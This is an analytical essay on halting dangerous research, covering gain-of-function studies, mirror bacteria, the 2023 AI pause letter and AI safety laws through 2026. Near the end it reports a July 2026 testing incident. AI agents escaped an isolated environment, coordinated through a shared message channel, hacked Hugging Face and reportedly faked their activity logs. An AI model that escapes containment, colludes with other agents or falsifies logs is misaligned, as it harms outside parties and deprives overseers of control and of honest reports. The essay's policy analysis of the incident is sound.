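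Even people who want tighter control disagree about the policy. Simon Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* welcomes the prohibitions and the review of borderline cases. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). A halt is easy to lift formally, but a laboratory that loses its staff during a long suspension may not be able to resume where it stopped. The tuberculosis projects suggest that this halt reaches well beyond the experiments that first caused alarm.

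### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

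In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The immune system, the viruses that prey on bacteria and many antibiotics all work by fitting the shapes of molecules, so they might not work on a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that such a bacterium would also have a disadvantage, since it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, cites British scientific advisers who say that reversed molecules might make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The danger is uncertain, but if the pessimists are right, an escaped mirror bacterium could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it, and there would be no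 second chance to contain it.

The signatories wanted the halt to last until there was convincing evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them. Several signatories had hoped to build them themselves. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American government grant for mirror-cell research.

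The mirror-life scientists did not wait for milder rules to fail. The alternative was to review each project, as the government already did for enhanced pathogens. Epstein found that the 2024 policy would not have covered a pathogen that was not a modified version of an existing one, and thought that a small change of wording could fix this. But review is meant to let some projects through, and the laboratory accidents of 2014 are a reason to doubt that containment would hold forever. The case for going straight to a halt is a forecast, and a fairly strong one, because a single escape could do enormous harm and abstaining gives up little, since medicine can have mirror molecules without mirror organisms. Like the Parliament of 1688 that Burke admired, the scientists tried to remove one part and keep the rest.

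Institutions have since moved toward their position. Follow-up meetings took place in Manchester, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and, in September 2026, in Singapore. Scientific advisers to the United Nations Secretary-General issued a warning in 2026. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the work that federal agencies may not fund. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against the research, and scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

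Mint reports that the moratorium has held so far. This is encouraging, but it has barely been tested, because it is easier to give up something nobody can build yet. The signatories thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) put it at ten to 30 years. The moratorium will be harder to maintain when a laboratory is close to succeeding, and by then a private funder or another government may be willing to pay for the work.

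### How far the precedents apply to AI

Mint argues that the mirror-life halt held because five conditions were present at once. The field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, no state had staked its competitive position on developing it first, the community was small, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. One success is not enough to show that all five are necessary. The Asilomar halt held even though the scientists there thought they could contain most of the risk. But that halt was much shorter, so a permanent halt may need more agreement than a temporary one.

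Funding is probably the largest difference between these cases and frontier AI. Much of the research in all three cases depended on public funds, so the American government could stop a gain-of-function project by declining to pay for it. Frontier AI companies raise private capital and compete for customers, so a government would normally need a law to stop them. Biologists also acted before there was much of an industry to resist them. Boyer signed Berg's letter two years before he co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of recombinant DNA, in 1976.

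Research on dangerous viruses is also easier to control because it requires specialized laboratories, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Large data centers are a partial equivalent for AI, but a trained model is a file that people can copy, and running it takes far less equipment than training it.

Regulators of frontier AI and gain-of-function research share one difficulty: they have to decide about an experiment before anyone knows its result. The 2014 pause listed three groups of viruses. In 2016 the government's advisers proposed asking instead whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen, whatever organism it started from. Some researchers objected that they could not know what an experiment would produce until they had done it. Epstein replies that a rule that waits for the result is useless because the dangerous pathogen would already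 exist. AI developers face the same uncertainty about new models. A limit on compute is closer to the list of viruses. Inspectors can check it in advance, but it may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A limit on dangerous abilities is closer to the advisers' proposal, and would lead to the same argument over what developers should have anticipated.

A halt only on models more capable than today's would resemble the mirror-life case in one respect, because nobody depends on those models yet. But the companies that expect to build them already have the staff, the chips and investors waiting for a return.

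## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Its signatories asked AI companies to do roughly what biologists had done in 1974 and stop some of their work until they had rules for it. Staff at the institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

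### The terms of the letter

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Existing systems would stay in use, and most AI research would continue.

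During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of compute, certify models and make companies liable for harm. The signatories therefore mostly wanted less radical reforms, and the halt was a way to gain time for them.

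Almost no rules aimed at frontier developers were in force at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief published that April, describes the few that existed or were on the way. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft. The United States had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which let a company identify a risk and simply accept it. American companies needed licenses to export advanced chips to certain countries, but not to train models at home. Some foreign companies had avoided the export rules by renting computing power from cloud providers.

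The signatories recommended both audits and liability, but argued that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed. In the April brief, the institute added that governments work slowly while competition pushes AI companies to move fast. The institute was predicting that reform would come too late, not that it would be too weak. A halt is a sensible response to that problem only if it lasts until the rules are in place.

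### Objections to the pause

Critics doubted that anyone could define a system "more powerful than GPT-4". *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argued that regulators would have to choose a measure of size, decide who applied it and close the loopholes. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed a threshold for the compute used in a training run. This would have worked better in 2023 than the critics suggested. According to an estimate in the institute's brief, GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, so there were few borderline cases. OpenAI had not published the true figure, but a regulator could have demanded it or picked a number for the threshold. Developers would have learned to get more out of the same compute, but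 that matters much less over six months than over ten years.

Enforcing the pause would have been harder. Brookings pointed out that no American agency had clear authority to order a halt, and thought violations would be almost impossible to detect without a whistleblower because computing power is easy to obtain. That is true in general, but few companies had the thousands of specialized chips that had to run for months to train a model like GPT-4. Still, even David Manheim, who wanted binding international limits, accepted in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. In practice, the halt would have depended on companies keeping their word.

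Brookings also predicted that when the six months ran out, people would disagree about whether to extend the pause, end it or replace it with something else. The signatories had proposed a long list of reforms, so the complaint that nobody had said what should come next is a little unfair. But the Future of Life Institute conceded that the reforms would take longer than six months, and in its April brief it asked for a pause until safety protocols were in place, which is a different proposal from a pause with an end date. Nobody knew, either, how to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a system was safe when its own developers could not explain how it worked.

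Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*, objected to waiting for confidence at all. He argued that people learn by trial and error and are terrible at predicting disasters, citing examples such as the mass famines that forecasters expected in the 1970s. He preferred OpenAI's approach of releasing weaker systems and learning from them before building stronger ones. But a pause would not have stopped anyone learning from GPT-4, which would have stayed on sale. The computer scientist Peter Stone, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes, supported a slower pace because he wanted some experience of how people use and misuse one model before companies race to build the next. Bailey's examples are also all false alarms, and if people are bad at foresight, they may be equally bad at predicting that a new system will be safe.

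Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) presents a better version of the trial-and-error argument. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Belrose argued that they need to repeatedly observe a model's behavior, choose a correction and check the result, and that a pause would confine them to models they could already control fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, produced theories that were mostly useless or misleading. This is a serious objection to a long pause but a minor one to a six-month pause, since GPT-4 was new and researchers had barely begun to study it.

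### The overhang argument

The objection that worried safety researchers most was that a pause might make AI progress more sudden. It runs as follows:

1. A model's abilities depend on the hardware that trains and runs it and on the methods its developers use.
2. A pause on large training runs does not stop chip makers from improving their chips. Researchers also keep having ideas, although they have fewer large models to test them on.
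3. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new hardware and ideas at once, so abilities that would have risen gradually jump instead. The "overhang" is the gap between what developers have built and what they could now build.
4. A jump is more dangerous than the same rise in small steps, because people have less time to test each model, correct its faults and use it to help check the next one.

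Belrose calculated that a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, since the amount it buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. At the same rate, though, a dollar would buy only about 15% more after six months.

Companies were also buying more chips each year. If their compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the largest training run after a six-month pause would have been a little over twice the size of the largest one before it. The Future of Life Institute estimated that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, with no pause between them. The overhang argument is therefore weak against a six-month pause and much stronger against one that lasts for years.

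There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up rapidly even after long pauses. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and rapid catching up followed. The closest case he found was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began. Engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft, and the record rose very quickly after someone put a jet engine in a car in 1963, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend.

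Heninger suggested several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely, investors and talented people leave a field that has been banned once, and suppliers improve their products more slowly when a major customer stops buying. The last reason fits AI well, because AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips. The first is less reassuring, because a pause that is never fully lifted causes no jump but is also what some opponents feared.

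A gradual end to the pause might also help. One critic in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* agreed that a jump becomes more likely if governments stop development and then remove every limit, but did not accept that they would have to remove them all. Belrose had already argued that even with a gradual release, developers would get better hardware faster than they otherwise would have.

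The Future of Life Institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Such a short pause was therefore a good answer to worries about rivals and overhang, but it was too short for the reforms it was meant to allow.

### Simple, conditional and regulatory pauses

In September 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarizes it. All the participants thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organizers could not find anyone to defend its proposal as written. People had signed it as a compromise between the different things they wanted.

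A *simple pause* starts immediately and lasts a fixed time. Alexander reports that most people expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If so, the pause would have stopped very little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

A *conditional pause* starts when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers or spreading copies of itself, and ends when its developer can show that the safeguards are good enough. This delays the halt until researchers have more advanced models to study, but it depends on tests that detect the danger early enough. Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) supports responsible scaling policies, in which companies voluntarily commit to such conditions. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married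 to Anthropic's president, thought that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on what would justify stopping. He also wrote that company policies could not replace regulation, and that if everyone shared his views the world would pause at once.

A *regulatory pause* lasts until some public body can review new models. Manheim wanted every country to pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or use of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Such a law would have given companies a reason to want the regulator to exist.

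The letter combined the fixed term of a simple pause with the aims of a regulatory one. In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the institute instead called for a prohibition that would last until certain conditions were met.

### What happened after the letter

No company paused. In May 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In November, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) also found no moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

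Governments did begin to act. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the European law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In July, seven leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the first binding rules came later. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The institute had an interest in claiming credit, and ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have drawn lawmakers' attention anyway. Manheim thought the pause was more a distraction than a serious proposal, but credited it with widening the range of policies people were willing to discuss.

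### Whether 2023 was too early

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now wants the industry to slow down, but he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

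He is mostly right about what the models could do. The Future of Life Institute had cited a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker on the freelancing site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out. This was an early sign of deception, but far short of a model pursuing a plan by itself. It is more debatable whether such models were worth studying. Karnofsky thought in October 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from them.

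Amodei's argument also covers only part of what the signatories wanted to do during the pause. Governments can hire inspectors, track chips and write liability rules without an advanced model to experiment on, and because this work takes years, it helps to start early. But they could have started in 2023 without a pause.

The main argument for halting early is that an industry is easier to stop before people have invested heavily in it. A commenter on *We're Not Ready* estimated that the companies trying to build human-level AI employed a few thousand people and had a few tens of billions of dollars in funding. By September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire was reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI might each raise tens or hundreds of billions by selling shares to the public. By then Amodei thought models had become extremely useful to study, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,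 2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. If people wait for good evidence before stopping an industry, it may be too large to stop by the time they have that evidence.

This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that a halt was feasible in 2023. The companies ignored the letter even though they were much smaller then. Amodei objects to stopping because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits, and both objections would also have applied in 2023.

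### The letter under the insufficiency test

The letter plainly fails the strict version of the test. No binding reform for frontier AI had been tried, so none had failed.

The case for the pause is somewhat stronger as a forecast that milder reforms would fail or come too late. The institute had evidence that the existing rules were inadequate, because one was voluntary and companies were evading another. It also had a plausible argument that new rules would come too slowly. It had little evidence that the audits and liability it recommended would fail if governments adopted them promptly, or that models trained in the next six months would do serious harm before governments acted. As far as anyone knows, those models caused no catastrophe that a pause would have prevented.

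A plain comparison gives different results for different pauses. The simple pause would have had small downsides and probably achieved little. Karnofsky thought an American law banning larger training runs until there was a convincing way to limit the risks would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and there was a good chance the next president would cancel it.

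The participants also disagreed about who had the burden of proof if the comparison was too close to call. Belrose placed it on supporters of a moratorium, because societies do not pause most new technologies. Manheim replied, in effect, that allowing unrestricted development is also a choice that needs justification. As in the wider dispute between precaution and permission, the answer depends on whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.

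## What lesser reform has achieved so far

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, governments had almost no rules for frontier developers, so nobody knew whether such rules worked. By December 2026, the leading companies had written safety policies, California and the European Union had laws in force, and one company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. There is now some evidence about lesser reform, but most of it concerns rules that require very little of developers.

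### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for staying with reform. They think AI may matter as much as electricity did, but they expect its effects to take decades because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. They also expect people to remain in control.

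Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, however AI turns out.

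The doubt applies to mild reform too, as O'Hara's knowledge principle does. The two authors therefore look for what they call "no regret" policies, which do not depend on an estimate. Examples include research on how criminals actually use AI, transparency requirements, incident reporting, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

These policies are part of a strategy of resilience, in which a society prepares to limit damage and recover from it. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, governments left access to computers unrestricted, and software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their operating systems and got better at sending out fixes. Similarly, suppliers who screen orders for synthetic DNA make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker has used AI.

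Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licenses, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. They think nonproliferation would fail because the methods are widely known and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defenses. Drastic measures would therefore make things worse if AI is a normal technology.

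That argument is mainly about who has powerful AI. A halt that bound everybody would not concentrate powerful AI in a few companies, although it would be at least as hard to enforce. If only some developers obeyed the halt, powerful AI would be concentrated in the others. The two authors accept that some measures they recommend, such as encouraging competition through open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if somebody built one. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

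In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The paper calls an intervention extraordinary if it acts on expected harms rather than harms that have occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The paper argues that a measure needs more justification the more of these features it has, and still more if a less restrictive alternative could deal with the risk.

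This is close to the forecast version of the insufficiency test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right and don't demand that the milder measure fail first. Their criteria also count less against some drastic measures than their conclusion suggests. A halt passed by a legislature would not bypass normal lawmaking, and a rule against a company's own dangerous experiments would restrict the party responsible for the danger.

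Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that American governments have done little to build resilience. Even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support, they had yet to see concrete federal action. They blame a federal government that struggles to pass and carry out ordinary policy, and warn that if it does not improve, it may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. This weakens their appeal to less restrictive alternatives, because an alternative that nobody adopts does not reduce risk. They would reply that governments should get better at ordinary policy, which is true but leaves open what to do in the meantime.

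Narayanan has since described a limit to the argument. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he wrote that people can stay in control without supervising every task if they have enough points at which to intervene. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those points. He doubts that it is close, but he considers it a more important target for regulation than the size of training runs. So a leading critic of drastic measures is open to regulating one kind of AI development before it has harmed anybody.

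### Company safety frameworks

The earliest reforms were responsible scaling policies, under which companies set their own conditions for developing AI further. Holden Karnofsky supported them during the 2023 pause debate, and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) he explained why companies should adopt them before anyone knew exactly what they should contain. He pointed out that a nuclear regulator assesses a short list of ways in which a reactor core could be damaged. The list for AI is longer and vaguer, good evidence about a dangerous model may not exist until the model does, and mature risk management could take decades.

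Karnofsky therefore wanted companies to develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and revising it. Google DeepMind similarly described its 2024 framework as exploratory and likely to change. Karnofsky rejected both stopping AI development until risk management matured and leaving AI unregulated until then. He asked critics to worry less about rigor and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions.

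Anthropic's experience supports part of this. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that when a company sets its requirements in advance, some that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the requirements can miss some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such mistakes in its own policy much faster than a legislature can correct them in a law.

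But if a company can easily revise a promise, it can also easily withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute isn't neutral, since it has campaigned for a halt. Still, its finding exposes a gap in Karnofsky's proposal, because counting revisions doesn't show whether a company is learning or backing out. Pausing would also have cost the companies more than anything else in these policies, so the promise to pause was the best test of whether voluntary commitments would hold.

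### Laws that require disclosure

Before California passed its weak AI law, it nearly passed a stronger one, Senate Bill 1047. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, get annual outside audits, and have a way to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress objected that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

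A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
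- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just at the revenue threshold.

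SB 53 does more than a voluntary policy, because a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and it gives the state no power to stop a training run or block a release.

New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law are also transparency laws, and Anthropic supported both. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but under the original timetable the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

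The EU also has an incident-reporting rule for AI, but its reach is uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the research institute LawAI, reports that OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report may partly explain this, and it wants regulators to read the rule broadly.

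Some critics expected disclosure laws to do harm as well as too little good. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, agreed that disclosure was urgent but argued that a weak law can make an industry look regulated while it carries on as before. They note that when activists wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, Microsoft supported a Washington state law that prescribed optional audits and consultation instead. If companies can use a weak reform to block a stronger one, the strict version of the insufficiency test has a practical problem, because those companies help choose which reform society tries.

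### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had supported these laws, but by June 2026 he thought they were no longer enough. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency, so that lawmakers could use what they learned to write more precise rules later.

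Amodei believes that they have now learned enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He thinks its skill at finding security flaws showed that frontier models can threaten the financial system and critical infrastructure. In the essay, he predicts that biological risks may follow soon, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come soon after.

The proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve new aircraft designs. Independent experts would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents in the same four areas.

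This is still lesser reform, since the same companies would keep building the same kind of AI. Amodei leaves room for more drastic measures if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but does not want to adopt them before the evidence supports them. That is a version of the conservative rule, in which each step is taken only after evidence that the previous one is too small. Amodei also admits that even the steps governments are now considering are at least a year behind the technology.

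Anthropic could benefit from the proposal, because a large company can afford tests that a small competitor might not be able to. But the proposal would also give the government power over Anthropic's own products, which the company would have had less reason to request if it only wanted to look responsible. A more serious weakness is that the government's power to block a model would apply to its release, whereas the accident a month later happened during testing inside a company.

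### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and was running them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They apparently expected to find something there to help with the test. At least one of the models involved had not been released.

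METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with Redwood Research, another research group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a place to leave one another messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face noticed and ended the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own testing.

The incident gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because the defense that worked was the victim's own security. But it also weakens one of their objections to restricting AI companies, that the restrictions fall on toolmakers rather than on the people who misuse the tools. The harm here came from the developer's own experiment, not from misuse by an outsider, so a strict rule for such experiments would apply to the party responsible.

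SB 53 had been in force for more than six months but did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident the law defines, two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

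The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. KQED describes the law as excluding the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems narrower than that, since it covers evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer might therefore argue that this category applied, but would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. With that much room for argument, many of the near misses that lawmakers most need to hear about will go unreported.

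The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let investigators in on terms it set. The investigators looked at an 18-day period beginning in late June, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can say how often such incidents happen at other companies. By September, Meta had disclosed incidents too.

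Wiener believes that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a pro-regulation policy group, thinks California could by then have been working on mandatory audits and duties to prevent such incidents. Both supported the bill. Nobody can show that an auditor would have found the fault in time. The critics who called the danger hypothetical in 2024 had asked for evidence, but the law that replaced the bill was too weak to produce much.

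California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The case relies mainly on older, general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition rather than on a statute about AI. It therefore tests Dickinson's view that ordinary law can deal with harm from new technology after it happens. Bonta wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

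The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments and faster intervention. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If that is right, it is a reason to doubt that suing companies one at a time will be enough and to favor rules that cover them all.

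### Auditors and the White House accord

California responded to the summer's events with two laws about auditors, which Newsom signed on September 9. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, stay independent of the client and keep records for ten years. SB 813 lets the state approve a higher tier of auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although an audit may help a company defend itself in court. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies.

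The federal government chose voluntary commitments. At the end of September, executives of the leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington to endorse what Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as a preference for self-regulation over government oversight. The meeting led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

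The accord gets auditors into companies much sooner than California's laws would. But an audit mainly helps the public if the auditor can look where it wants and publish what it finds, and if somebody has to act on the result. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigators show why the first condition matters. Companies that accept auditors voluntarily can also stop, just as several dropped their promises to pause.

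An outside review from October suggests what such an audit might find. METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report and judged that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models pursuing their own goals had probably been low in July 2026, as the company claimed. But METR thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

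This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards will hold, since they have not had to. As models become more capable, the main reason for the low risk will disappear. People who want a halt can fairly cite the review as evidence that present safeguards are unproven, but not as evidence that better ones would fail.

### Whether reform has failed or has hardly been tried

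One can read this record as a failure of reform. Companies withdrew their most important promises once keeping them looked expensive. The first American law on frontier safety did not require a report of the first large attack by escaped AI agents, and OpenAI did not report another incident to European regulators. OpenAI also kept testing for weeks after it noticed something wrong. This happened at a well-funded company that had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, and it did not require an unusually clever model or a hostile government.

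The other reading is that governments have barely tried. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, no American law required an independent test of a frontier model or allowed an official to stop a dangerous one. SB 53 had been in force since January. In February, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quoted Wiener saying it was too soon to judge the law. By then the Trump administration was trying to discourage states from regulating AI at all.

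The second reading fits the facts better. Voluntary restraint and a reporting rule with a high threshold failed, but they are two of the weakest reforms available. Their failure doesn't show that compulsory testing, an inspector with access to internal experiments or heavy liability would fail too. Under the strict version of the insufficiency test, society is therefore justified in going beyond voluntary policies and disclosure, but only as far as binding rules of the kind Amodei proposes.

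Supporters of a halt can argue that strong reform may not arrive before it is needed, because American lawmakers have known about these proposals since at least 2023 and have vetoed, narrowed or delayed them. The record since then is better evidence for this prediction than anything the Future of Life Institute had when it made the same one. But the prediction also counts against a halt, because a legislature that will not require an audit is unlikely to shut down an industry worth far more than the audit would cost.

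That reply is not quite conclusive, because strong measures are sometimes easier to adopt than good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that resilience needs many agencies, new funding and patient cooperation, while a president can restrict companies by invoking emergency powers. A frightened government might therefore go straight from doing almost nothing to imposing a badly designed halt. This gives people on both sides a reason to want binding reform soon. Such reform would make a halt unnecessary if it worked, and would otherwise still leave the government with inspectors who know where the chips are and what the companies are doing.

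### What a fair trial would take

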